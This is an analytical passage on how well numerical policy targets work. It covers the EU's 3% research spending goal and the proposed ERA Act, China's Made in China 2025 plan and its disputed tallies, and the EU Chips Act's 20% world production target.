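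Within the emissions target, EnergyVille reports much stronger cuts in the trading system than in transport, buildings and agriculture. Binding law covered all of these sectors, but in the trading system it applied to the companies that produced the emissions, while elsewhere it applied to governments, which then had to persuade drivers, homeowners and farmers. On preliminary data, 21 of the 27 countries met their national limits for those other sectors. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Malta did not, and had to use flexibilities such as buying spare quota from other countries. Part of the gap between sectors arises because replacing a coal plant is cheaper than replacing millions of boilers. Still, the law seems to have worked best where it applied to those who controlled the result and made failure cost them money.

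### One number, three deadlines

The EU has three times set a target of spending 3% of GDP on research and development, with neither a binding law nor an obvious policy tool for reaching it. When EU leaders first chose the target in Barcelona in 2002, spending was about 1.8% of GDP. They renewed the target in Europe 2020, and the current deadline is 2030.

The EU spent 2.2% of its GDP on research in 2025, the latest year with data. The Brussels Times' *EU research spending hits €422b but stagnates against economic growth* (2026) reports that this was only 0.1 percentage points higher than in 2015, though the share rose in 20 countries. Six countries spent 3% or more, led by Sweden at 3.5% and Austria at 3.4%. The 2020 figure of 2.3% slightly overstated progress, because GDP shrank that year while research budgets held up.

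The phrase "3% of GDP" hides how much growth it demands. To raise a ratio, the top must grow faster than the bottom. Going from 1.82% to 3% in ten years means solving

1.82 × (1 + x)¹⁰ = 3

which gives x ≈ 0.051. Research spending has to grow about 5% a year faster than GDP, for ten years running. If the economy grows by 2% a year, research must grow by about 7%. In 2002 the leaders gave themselves only eight years.

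| Deadline | Starting level | Years available | Growth above GDP needed each year | Growth above GDP achieved each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.8% in 2002 | 8 | About 6.5% | About 1.3% |
| 2020 | 2.0% in 2010 | 10 | About 4% | About 1.3% |
| 2030 | 2.2% in 2025 | 5 | About 6.5% | |

To meet the 2030 goal, the EU therefore has to raise research spending as a share of GDP as fast as the 2010 goal required, about five times as fast as it has managed so far.

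Research spending rose by 63% between 2015 and 2025, from €258.7 billion to €422 billion, or 5% a year. But GDP, also in current prices, grew by roughly 4.5% a year, so nearly all of the increase was needed to keep pace with GDP. If GDP keeps growing at that rate, research spending would have to rise by about 11% every year until 2030 to reach 3% of GDP. The Commission estimates that this requires €560 billion in extra investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* (2026). Raising spending steadily from 2.2% to 3% of GDP over the five years would take a similar amount of extra money.

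The Barcelona target is usually read as requiring companies to fund research worth 2% of GDP and governments to fund 1%. Two years before the first deadline, the economist Bruno van Pottelsberghe (2008) reported in *Europe's R&D* that company-funded research in the EU had risen from 0.86% of GDP in 1995 to 0.94% in the mid-2000s. It would have had to more than double to reach 2%.

Governments could have met the public part of the target by themselves, but public spending fell from 0.66% to 0.61% of GDP over the same period. No member state had reached 1%, though Sweden, Austria and Finland were close. Government funding also fell as a share of GDP in the United States and Japan, but companies there more than made up for it.

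The national targets of the Lisbon years didn't help. Van Pottelsberghe found that the further a country was from 3% in 2004, the bigger the increase it promised, and that some governments announced targets two to four times their actual level. He called many of these targets wishful thinking.

### What a country makes

Van Pottelsberghe had a more basic objection, which applies even to a government that takes the target seriously. Industries differ enormously in how much research they do. Makers of electronics, computers and medicines spend a large part of their income on it, while food companies, paper mills and most services spend very little. National research intensity is the sum, over all industries, of each industry's share of GDP multiplied by its own research intensity:

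national intensity = Σ (industry's share of GDP × industry's research intensity)

Suppose two countries each have only two industries, electronics and everything else. In both countries, electronics companies spend 20% of their value added (their contribution to GDP) on research, and all other companies spend 1%. Electronics makes up 10% of GDP in country A and 3% in country B.

- Country A: 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%
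- Country B: 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 1% = 1.57%

Country A is nearly at the Barcelona target of 3% and country B is barely halfway there, although every company in B spends the same share of its value added on research as its counterpart in A. B has no easy way to reach 3%. Its electronics companies could raise their research spending from 20% of value added to about 68%. Every company in the country could nearly double its research spending. Or the electronics industry could grow from 3% of the economy to 10.5%, which would be a large change in the structure of the economy.

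A league table can even put countries in the wrong order. Suppose that in a country C, as specialised as B, electronics companies spend 25% on research and all other companies spend 1.2%. Companies in C spend a larger share on research than those in A in both industries, but C ranks below A because its national figure is only 1.9%.

Van Pottelsberghe and a colleague used data on about 20 industries in ten countries from 1991 to 2002, and found that industrial specialisation explained differences in research intensity much better than any other feature of the countries did. After they adjusted for specialisation, only Sweden and, to a lesser extent, the United States stood above the rest. Japan and Finland both spent well over 3% of GDP on research, but this was about what would be expected from their mix of industries.

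Finland's research spending fell from about 3.7% of GDP in 2009, well above the EU target, to about 2.7% in 2016, after Nokia's mobile phone business collapsed. This drop had more to do with one company's products than with research policy.

Van Pottelsberghe attributed the American exception to the size of the market, because a company earns more from its research when it can sell a new product to the whole country under one set of rules. In 2004, a patent valid in 13 European countries cost more than €20,000, while a US patent cost €1,800. EU leaders had promised a single patent for 2001, but it arrived in 2023 and did not cover every member state. For Sweden he pointed to universities, because the country spent a larger share of GDP on academic research than any other OECD member. He thought this spending attracted company laboratories, though his evidence was mostly a correlation across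 countries.

He concluded that a target for company research was either wishful thinking or an unannounced industrial policy. He proposed that governments commit to spending 1% of GDP themselves and work on what makes research profitable, such as patents, a common market for technology and good universities.

### The case for keeping 3%

A country's industrial structure can change, as van Pottelsberghe acknowledged. He attributed the large increases in Finland, Denmark and Sweden mainly to a shift towards industries that do more research. Belgium's spending rose by 0.9 percentage points between 2015 and 2025, to 3.3% of GDP. Austria's was about 2.5% in 2006. These are small, rich countries, but they weaken any claim that a country can only spend what its industries dictate. If the EU wants more of its economy to be in electronics, medicines and software, progress towards 3% is an indicator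 of whether this is happening, and the objection that the target is hidden industrial policy is weaker than it was in 2008.

China's research intensity has risen from 1.5% in 2006 to above the EU's. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU commissioner for research, said of the 3% target in September 2025 that "if we want to be competitive, this target is already low", according to ERA Portal Austria (2025).

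The 3% target is also useful in budget debates. Science|Business reports that the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, has proposed exempting research spending from the EU's deficit limits until the Union reaches the target. Without an agreed figure, the exemption would have no natural end point. A common benchmark also suits research better than most policies because of the spillovers that Pisani-Ferry and Sapir noted.

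These are good reasons to want more research and to keep measuring it, but weaker reasons to set a deadline. No government faced consequences for missing the 3% target in 2010 and 2020, and a third deadline that requires spending to rise 11% every year is unlikely to change finance ministers' decisions. Ministers could meet a target of 1% of GDP for public research, as van Pottelsberghe suggested, by passing a budget, and voters would know whom to blame if the target was missed.

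### The 2026 proposal

Since 2000 the EU has been trying to build a European Research Area, in which researchers and knowledge move between countries as freely as goods do. The Commission also concluded that the area's voluntary agenda had brought progress but could not remove the structural barriers, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)62* (2025). It listed public and private investment below 3% of GDP among the remaining problems. Most member states had until then rejected binding legislation on research, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ERA Act*, but the Commission thought that global crises and worries about competitiveness had created an opening for it.

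The EU's answer was a law, the European Research Area Act, which was at first supposed to address research spending. Zaharieva said that it would give industry and public authorities incentives to reach 3%, and the Commission planned a new coordination mechanism for the target. *EU's research plan faces calls to dismantle borders, boost funding*, in The Brussels Times, reported that the Commission was still describing national commitments to raise spending. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* by 399 votes to 78, complaining that few countries met the target. In June the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) wrote that the act would seek to ensure investment in line with 3%.

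The commitment then weakened. The European Commission's *ERA Act* page, which described the plan before its adoption, had an item headed "Investment Target", but the text under it mentioned only improving the performance of national research systems.

The Commission adopted its proposal for the European Research Area (ERA) Act on 2 December 2026. Mugur (2026), in *Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*, describes it as the first EU regulation designed to deepen the single market for research, with free movement and scientific freedom as its main themes. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, welcome it because it would stop public authorities from subjecting research questions to political approval or punishing researchers for what they lawfully say about their work.

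The proposed Act is much weaker on spending. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a response from an alliance of research institutes, notes that the Act acknowledges the 3% ambition and would require multi-year national plans, but sets no binding national spending targets. Governments also wrote national research plans after the Lisbon relaunch in 2005, and van Pottelsberghe's figures show how little those plans achieved.

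The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, and either could try to change it. EU-LIFE wants them to make the investment provisions more concrete. The Parliament may agree, but if the ministers did too, they would be accepting an obligation that most of their governments have so far refused, and two-thirds of it would depend on companies they do not run.

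## Made in China 2025

In May 2015 China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year plan to modernise the country's factories. China already manufactured more than any other country, but the plan called its industry "large but not strong" and highly dependent on foreign technology. The government wanted China to join the world's manufacturing powers by 2025 and to reach the front rank by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic.

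The plan covered ten sectors: information technology (including chips), machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships, rail equipment, electric and energy-saving vehicles, power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. Chinese officials had far more ways to act on their targets than EU leaders did, but they stopped talking about the plan after about three years.

### Official and unofficial numbers

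The State Council's plan included a table of indicators for 2020 and 2025. For example, large manufacturers were to raise research spending from 0.95% of revenue in 2015 to 1.68% in 2025 and cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 40%. None of these indicators was a market share, but the plan did aim for China to make 40% of its core basic components and key basic materials domestically by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The components include parts for aircraft, trains, communications equipment and household appliances, according to USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*.

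Most of the other market-share numbers come from the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), a separate document with more than 250 targets. The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, led by a vice premier, finished it that September. For mobile network equipment, the committee wanted Chinese-made products to take 80% of the Chinese market and 40% of the world market by 2025.

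The Chinese government has called the roadmap non-binding, and its industry ministry described it as purely scientific. But Ma Kai, then a vice premier, and other officials publicly endorsed it, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for a US commission that advises Congress on China. Major banks also named national plans such as the roadmap as guidance for their lending, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Companies that wanted loans therefore had good reason to treat the roadmap's numbers as official.

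The 70% goal had a level and a date, but nobody fixed its indicator. Boullenois and colleagues found that the roadmap uses "self-sufficiency" in three ways:

- the share of the Chinese market that goods made in China hold, whoever owns the factory
- the share of goods that Chinese companies design and make themselves
- the share of parts that are both local and under Chinese control

A robot from a German-owned factory in Shanghai counts toward the target if it covers everything made in China, but not if it covers only what Chinese companies make. One executive told Boullenois and colleagues that companies had been "quietly told" their production in China could count. The researchers suspect that the vagueness was intentional, and their interviews suggest that production from foreign-owned factories often stopped counting once local companies could compete.

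### Money, markets and local governments

The EU's Lisbon Strategy relied on peer pressure and got little extra money. China spent about 1.7% of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than it spent on defence, according to Blaugher and colleagues.

Much of the new money came through guidance funds, state investment funds that bring in other public and private investors and buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. By 2017 there were nearly 800 of them, together worth 2.2 trillion yuan (more than $300 billion). The largest, for chips, has raised about $94 billion since 2014. State banks also lent cheaply to favoured companies, and the government let companies deduct more and more of their research spending from taxable income.

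Direct grants, the most visible kind of subsidy, changed less. Boullenois and colleagues found that the average grant to listed companies rose by 80% between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than GDP. Companies outside the ten sectors gained at least as much from the increase as those inside them.

The state also controlled many of the customers. Chinese airlines, most of them state-owned, have bought no foreign regional jets since a Chinese model became available in 2015. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis, and from 2015 to 2019 an electric car qualified for subsidies only if its battery was Chinese-made. The government also made foreign companies form joint ventures or hand over technology in return for market access.

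Local governments turned the plan into their own programmes, often with their own funds, and many backed the same industries. According to Blaugher and colleagues, makers of computer-controlled machine tools lost their subsidies when some local governments moved on to robots, another industry in the plan, and some of the toolmakers went bankrupt.

### The name disappears

At one point the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was writing about the plan six days a week on average, according to The Wire China. US trade officials mentioned the plan 116 times in a 2018 report on Chinese trade practices, and it became one of Washington's central justifications for a trade fight, as CNN (2018) reported. The United States then put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, citing industries in the plan.

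Beijing responded by dropping the name. Officials began to play it down in 2018, and by 2019 they had left it out of policy lists and major speeches. The government also took many related documents off its websites, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved*.

The policy continued, however. Tax relief for innovation grew by 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022, nearly tripling after the name had begun to disappear. The government launched the third and largest round of its chip fund in 2024. The expert committee published new editions of its roadmap in 2019 and 2023, and dropped "Made in China 2025" from the title of the 2023 edition. Officials adopted new slogans, such as "new productive forces" in 2023, which covers more industries than the original ten. Zenglein and Holzmann had already concluded in *Evolving Made in China 2025*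 (2019) that Beijing's aims were unchanged.

The Chinese government stopped mentioning the Made in China 2025 targets because they had alarmed its trading partners, but it continued the policy. Someone who tracked only speeches would have concluded in 2019 that the target had been abandoned, even though tax rules and investment funds showed that the policy was still growing. In England, by contrast, the *Health of the Nation* strategy lost its effect on local policy as it faded from official documents in the 1990s. The Chinese government's motive also differed from that of many companies, which often stop mentioning their emissions targets because they are going to miss them.

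The government's silence did weaken accountability at home, because officials no longer had to explain in public which targets they had missed. Newspapers, foreign researchers and business groups did most of the public assessment instead.

### Results by sector

Blaugher and colleagues compared the 2015 roadmap with the latest data they could find in late 2025. These are some of its main market targets outside chips:

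| Product | Target for 2025 | Latest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | 80% of Chinese market | About 91% (2024) | Met |
| Wind, solar and nuclear equipment | 80% of Chinese market | Wind over 95% by 2015; solar over 80% of world market by 2023 | Met |
| High-tech ships | 50% of world market | 38% to 48% of new orders for gas carriers | Partly met |
| Industrial robots | 70% of Chinese market | 52% (2024) | Missed |
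| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% of Chinese market | About 33% | Missed |
| High-value medical devices | 70% of hospital purchases | 26% to 52%, depending on type (2024) | Missed |
| Large passenger aircraft | 10% of Chinese market | 7% (2024) | Missed |
| Rail equipment | 40% of sales abroad | 16% | Missed |

Electric vehicles are the clearest success. The roadmap's target was for Chinese companies to sell three million a year by 2025, and they passed it in 2021. BYD, the largest of them, sold 69,222 in 2015 and more than 4.2 million in 2024. Six of the world's ten largest makers of electric-car batteries are Chinese.

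Even for electric cars, the result depends on what is counted. Boullenois and colleagues put Chinese companies' share of the domestic market at almost 52% in 2023, which would miss the target. One year of growth cannot explain the gap between 52% and 91%, so the two studies must be counting different companies or vehicles. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, gives 90% for the first half of 2024, which supports the higher figure.

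The plan failed most clearly in passenger aircraft. COMAC, the state-owned manufacturer, promised its first C919 jet for 2019 and delivered it in 2023. It delivered only 13 in 2024, though it reports more than a thousand orders. American companies made up almost three-fifths of the jet's main suppliers in 2020, and China's own engine for it is still in trials. The state provided money and guaranteed buyers, but it could not make the few foreign companies that know how to build the jet's main systems share that knowledge.

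This contrast holds across most of the ten sectors. Chinese companies gained most where no foreign company had an established lead, as in electric cars, or where they could grow quickly in a huge home market. In high-speed rail, foreign train makers taught Chinese partners their methods to get a share of the largest rail-building programme in the world. China could not demand the same of foreign chipmakers by threatening to shut them out, because its export factories needed their chips.

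Chinese companies also found it much easier to win the cheap end of a market than the expensive end. They supply about 90% of the country's farm machinery, but foreign brands hold about 80% of the high-end market. Chinese companies are 80% to 90% self-sufficient in mid-range robot components but still import 90% of their ball screws, the precision parts that turn rotation into straight movement.

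### How self-sufficient is China in chips?

The State Council set the 70% goal for basic components and materials in general, though commentators often measure Chinese chips against it. Boullenois and colleagues point out that the plan has no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips. The roadmap only has a projection that the output of China's chip industry would meet 41% of domestic demand in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. A steady rise between the 2020 and 2030 figures would give about 62% in 2025.

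| Measure | What it counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap projection | "Local value of output" as a share of Chinese demand | 41% (2015), 49% (2020), 75% (2030) |
| Self-sufficiency, Blaugher and colleagues | Chips that industry in China buys from local suppliers | 16.6% (2020), about 30% expected by end of 2025 |
| Memory chips, Boullenois and colleagues | Domestic producers' sales as a share of sales in China | None (2015), 10% to 15% (2022) |
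| Older types of logic chip, Blaugher and colleagues | Chinese firms' share of world production capacity | 19% (2015), 33% (2023) |

The 41% and 16.6% figures must measure different things, because China's chip industry did not shrink by more than half between 2015 and 2020. The roadmap's figure appears to count all the revenue of the industry in China, from chip design to packaging, and may include chips for export. Blaugher and colleagues measure what buyers in China get from local suppliers, but do not say whether a foreign-owned factory in China counts as local. They cite two analysts who thought the roadmap rested on "highly questionable assumptions" about how competitive the industry already was.

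On the narrower measure, China had reached less than half of its 70% target by the deadline, after the state had put more than $150 billion into the industry. That is roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS Act of 2022. The spending added a lot of capacity for older chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and some analysts expect China to meet its own demand for them by 2030. China still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine circuits with short-wavelength light and is used to make the most advanced chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at high cost.

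Some companies also gamed the quotas. Companies ordered to use Chinese chips sometimes put them in backup functions and kept foreign ones for critical work, according to Boullenois and colleagues. This counts towards the quota but doesn't reduce dependence on foreign chips.

### Why the tallies disagree

In 2024 the South China Morning Post compiled more than 260 *Made in China 2025* goals, mostly from official books, and found that China had met over 86% of them. A year and a half later, Blaugher and colleagues listed 40 targets in their tables. They judged that China had met 14, or about a third, partly met five and missed 19. They could not judge the other two.

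The two counts differ mainly in what they treat as a goal. Many of the newspaper's goals are technical, and China meets them once a Chinese company can make the product. For example, the newspaper counts one goal as met because a Chinese magnetic resonance scanner exceeds the planned field strength by 70%. Blaugher and colleagues count what hospitals buy, and only about a quarter of medical imaging equipment comes from Chinese suppliers. In chips, the newspaper finds most goals achieved, while Blaugher and colleagues count all three of their targets as missed.

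The two counts also treat missed deadlines differently. China finished its space station in 2022, two years late, which is a success in the newspaper's count and a miss in the other. Blaugher and colleagues are more generous when they judge whole sectors than individual targets. They say China broadly succeeded in half of the sectors, including shipbuilding, although they mark two of the three shipbuilding targets as only partly met.

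Other assessors hardly count targets at all:

| Assessment | What it judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post, 2024 | Over 260 goals, each with equal weight | Over 86% met |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Global position in 13 technologies | Leads in five, competitive in seven |
| Blaugher and colleagues, 2025 | 40 targets for market share, local content and technology | 14 met; half of sectors broadly successful |
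| Boullenois and colleagues, 2025 | Dependence on imports and foreign firms, competitiveness, technology | Strong on all four in rail and power equipment, mixed or weak in most others |

*Made in China 2025* (2025), by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, rates each sector on a scale from dependence to technological leadership, using desk research, a survey and comments from member companies. NBC Connecticut reported that the study found clear leadership only in shipbuilding, high-speed rail and electric cars. Blaugher and colleagues' summary of the study lists power equipment instead of high-speed rail.

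The assessors' interests also differ. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented its count as proof that US sanctions had not worked. The US Chamber of Commerce represents companies that compete with subsidised Chinese rivals, so it has reason to stress the plan's success. The 2025 study by Boullenois and colleagues gives nearly as much space to China's remaining weaknesses as to its gains. But Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a later report for the Chamber, sums up the study by saying outcomes tracked the original ambitions "to a striking degree".

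A team from the Chinese Academy of Engineering has a less flattering measure, which scores nine countries on the strength of their manufacturing, including its efficiency, brands and research as well as its size. China ranked fourth in 2012, behind the United States, Japan and Germany, and was still fourth in 2022. Its score rose from 89 to 124, almost level with Japan's 126, but the United States' score rose to 182.

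### What it cost

A company can meet a market-share target by selling more at a loss if the state keeps lending to it. According to Mischer, at least a fifth of Chinese industrial companies are losing money, a share last seen in the early 2000s, and electric-car makers are in a price war. Profits at Chinese makers of computer-controlled machine tools fell by 76.6% in 2024. In a presentation of its study, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China concluded that most of the plan's overarching targets had been met but that this had not produced healthy industries.

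Boullenois and colleagues describe "profound waste", much of it in duplicate local projects. Economy-wide productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, stagnated over the decade. They also think the focus on factories held back support for consumers, so China makes far more of some goods than its people buy and exports the rest. Mischer thinks the Chinese government accepts these losses because it hopes one of the many companies in each field will eventually make a breakthrough.

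Other countries then reacted to the exports. The EU has taken trade measures against Chinese electric cars, solar panels and telecoms equipment, three of the plan's most prominent successes, according to the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China's *European Chamber Highlights Costs of China's Technological Leadership Ambitions* (2025). In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It also persuaded allies to limit their exports of the machines. Blaugher and colleagues think these restrictions probably delayed China's advanced chip industry.

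The published targets partly caused this reaction. Boullenois and colleagues note that the explicit market-share numbers alarmed trade experts by suggesting that Beijing meant to decide the outcome of world competition. Washington had other reasons to restrict chips, including their use in AI and weapons, so it might have imposed the controls even if the plan had contained no numbers. Some restrictions helped China towards its targets. Chinese cotton-picking machines now dominate the home market largely because US sanctions over forced labour in Xinjiang, the main cotton region, cut off foreign machines.

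### Without the plan

China was growing quickly as an industrial power before 2015. The New Zealand government thinks that the plan set clearer goals and coincided with "a notable acceleration in growth", according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026). The trends in China's share of world output do not show an acceleration:

| Indicator | Before the plan | After the plan |
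|---|---|---|
| Share of world shipbuilding | 5% (1999) to 36% (2015), or 1.9 points a year | 36% (2015) to 53% (2024), or 1.9 points a year |
| Share of world manufacturing | 14% (2008) to 26% (2015), or 1.7 points a year | 25.9% (2015) to 28.8% (2023), or 0.4 points a year |

The test is rough, because a share becomes harder to raise as it grows and the 2008 financial crisis hit China's competitors hard. Without the plan, the slowdown in manufacturing might have been sharper. The shipbuilding target, for example, followed the trend, and Blaugher and colleagues say China was already on course to dominate both ships and power equipment.

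A better comparison is between sectors inside and outside the plan. Boullenois and colleagues found that China's share of world exports grew faster in most of the plan's sectors than in the rest of manufacturing. Between 2015 and 2023, it rose from 28% to 40% in power equipment and from 3% to 9% in vehicles. But the experts who wrote the roadmap based their targets partly on market forecasts, so some of these sectors would probably have grown faster anyway. A company-level study that Boullenois and colleagues cite found that the plan steered subsidies into research at the companies it targeted but did not substantially raise their productivity or profits.

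Without the 2015 plan, China would still have had subsidies, state banks and restrictions on foreign companies, since it had promoted electric cars since 2007 and had a programme for strategic industries from 2010. But foreign executives told Boullenois and colleagues that 2015 was a turning point, when discrimination against their companies became national policy and focused more on advanced technology. The plan probably made existing policies stronger and better coordinated, a smaller effect than most of the tallies imply.

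China's success in commercial drones suggests that numerical targets were not essential. The roadmap sets only vague goals for drones, perhaps because the Chinese company DJI already had half the North American market in 2015. DJI now has almost 70% of the world market, with the help of state subsidies and investment but without a market-share target.

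## The European Union's target of a 20% share of world chip production

In March 2021 the European Commission set a target for the EU to make at least 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by 2030, measured by value. It presented this as a doubling of the EU's existing share, which it put at 10%. Chinese planners had backed their market-share goals with state funds, state banks and state-owned customers, but the Commission had little money of its own and no power over the companies that build chip factories.

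### Where the number came from

The EU had set a similar goal in 2013. Neelie Kroes, then a Commission vice-president, said that Europe should overtake the United States in chip production, but the strategy she announced aimed only to reverse the decline in the EU's share of world supply and bring that share closer to the EU's share of world GDP within a decade. That meant doubling the value of the chips made in Europe. Eleven chief executives of electronics companies wrote a plan that called for €50 billion to €60 billion of public investment. EU and national budgets accounted for only €8.9 billion of this, and the executives expected most of the rest to come as loans from the European Investment Bank.

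European chipmaking capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, according to the European Court of Auditors' report *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The EU's share of world production fell from about 10% in 2013 to about 9% in 2020, and the Commission never fully evaluated why the strategy had failed.

During the pandemic carmakers ran out of chips, and German car production fell to its 1975 level. The Commission put the 20% target into its Digital Compass, a list of digital goals for 2030, and in December 2022 the European Parliament and national governments wrote it into an EU decision. The target is not binding, because nobody faces a penalty for missing it.

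The Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, was the main instrument. Under it, the EU pays for research facilities, national governments may subsidise "first-of-a-kind" factories that bring a new technology to the EU, and officials watch for shortages. The Commission announced €43 billion of "policy-driven" investment by 2030 and made the 20% target the Act's overall objective. It skipped the usual impact assessment and public consultation, citing the urgency of the chip shortage. The auditors pointed out that many of the 2013 measures had run only to 2020, so a successor was overdue regardless of the shortage.

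### A baseline from a different statistic

The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres. These figures label generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. In 2020 only two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made 5-nanometre chips. No factory in the EU could make anything below 22 nanometres, so the EU would have had to build its share of cutting-edge production from zero.

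The 10% came from another statistic, the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. The table compares the different measures, using figures from the auditors' report and its summary, the European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025).

| Measure | What it counts | EU share |
|---|---|---|
| Target as worded | Value of cutting-edge chips made in the EU | Zero in 2020 |
| Commission's baseline | Revenue of EU-based companies across the whole chip industry, including machines and materials | 9.9% (2019), 9.8% (2022), 11.7% forecast for 2030 |
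| Manufacturing capacity | Chips of all types made in the EU, whoever owns the factory | About 9% in 2020 |

The choice of measure determines which companies help to meet the target. An American company's factory in Germany would count under the target's wording but add nothing to the revenue of EU-based companies. Conversely, the Dutch company ASML, which sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, raises the EU's revenue share even when those machines go to factories in Taiwan.

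The target also had little to do with the shortage that prompted the Act, because carmakers and other European manufacturers had not run out of cutting-edge chips. In a 2022 Commission survey, they mostly expected to need chips of 65 to 90 nanometres, which are many generations older.

### The arithmetic of a share

To raise its share of a growing market, a region has to outgrow everyone else:

growth in output = (target share ÷ starting share) × growth of the world market

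To raise its share from 10% to 20% while the world market doubles, the EU would have to quadruple its output. The auditors also concluded that the EU would have to roughly quadruple production capacity by 2030. Quadrupling in ten years takes growth of about 15% a year, but European capacity grew by about 5% a year in the decade to 2022.

The required output also changes with the market forecast. In 2022 the world market was worth about $600 billion, and a 9.8% share of that is about $59 billion. The next table shows the output a 20% share would require at later market sizes. The first projection comes from the auditors and the others from European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026).

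| World market | 20% of it | Multiple of the EU's 2022 level |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (older projection for 2030) | $200 billion | 3.4 |
| $1.51 trillion (projection for 2026) | $302 billion | 5.1 |
| $1.91 trillion (projection for 2027) | $382 billion | 6.5 |

The multiples are rough, because the EU's share covers machines and materials as well as chips. Still, the market is now on course to pass the size once forecast for 2030 in 2026, mainly because of demand for AI chips. European companies are strongest in chips for cars, power systems and industrial machines, where demand has grown much more slowly. If they had 10% of the world market in 2025 and raised their sales by 10% in 2026, their share would fall to about 5.8%, because the market is set to grow by 90% that year.

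Rival governments have share targets too. Taiwan wants 80% of advanced chip production by 2033, and the US government has said it is on track for 30% of world production by 2032. The dates and definitions differ, but if Taiwan and the EU both met their targets, they would leave no advanced chip production for the United States or South Korea.

The investment figures also suggest that the EU will miss its target. In 2022 ASML estimated that the EU needed €63 billion of investment by 2030 just to keep an 8% share, and €251 billion to reach 20%. ASML benefits when anyone builds a chip factory, so it had a reason to estimate high. But the Commission expected only €86 billion from the Chips Act, including private money. According to an industry forecast that the auditors cite, the EU will attract about 7% of the world's chip investment between 2024 and 2032.

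### Who held the money

The Commission controlled very little of the money it announced. It assumed that private companies would match the €43 billion, for a total of €86 billion. About €4.5 billion of that total, or 5%, came from EU programmes that the Commission manages directly or through a joint body with governments and industry. National governments and companies were to provide almost all the rest. The Commission has to approve national subsidies, but it cannot direct them towards the 20% target.

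National governments had not divided the target among themselves either. The auditors visited Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and none of the three had said what it would contribute. Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors that they saw 20% as an aspiration rather than a realistic goal. As with the Lisbon employment target, no government was responsible for meeting the EU's common target.

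Monitoring was also weak. The Act listed nine indicators for its research programme but set no target values for them, and it had no indicators for new factories. The Commission tracked planned factories through press releases, negotiations and notices from governments. Neither the governments nor the subsidised companies had to report on progress. The Commission also had no information on national tax breaks for chipmakers, which can be far larger than EU grants. Two Dutch companies received €3.1 billion in tax reductions between 2018 and 2022, while EU funding for the whole Dutch chip industry averaged €66 million a year.

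The auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20% and cited the Commission's own forecast of 11.7%. Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, said the EU "urgently needs a reality check", according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025). The auditors wanted the Commission to carry out that check by the end of 2025.

In its reply, the European Commission (2025) accepted this recommendation only in part and rejected the deadline. It promised instead to reassess by June 2026 whether 20% was feasible, and possibly to revise the target. It also credited the Act with more than €80 billion of investment in chip factories, which it thought had helped to maintain "or maybe even" increase the EU's market share.

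### What happened to the factories

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the €80 billion as "announced or planned" investment. By the end of 2025, the Commission had approved only eleven first-of-a-kind projects, totalling €31.6 billion of public and private money.

The American chipmaker Intel scrapped the largest announced project, a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*. This was a heavy loss for the 20% target in particular. The auditors examined 13 first-of-a-kind projects that companies had started or proposed. Only two involved chips below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker behind both had already put them on hold. The industry has so few companies that one company's decision can undo much of the EU's plan.

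The surviving projects are useful but mostly less advanced:

- In Dresden, a joint venture led by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is building a factory that will bring a more modern type of transistor to the EU, though not below 5 nanometres.
- In Novara, in northern Italy, the company Silicon Box plans the EU's first plant for advanced packaging, the step that joins several chips into one component.
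- In Catania, in Sicily, STMicroelectronics is building a complex for silicon carbide chips, which handle high power in products such as electric cars. The Commission already calls it the largest of its kind in the world, although the auditors expect its main factory to reach full capacity only by 2032.

New plants also take four to five years to build, so a factory that the Commission approved in 2025 may not start production until 2030.

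### Would they have come anyway?

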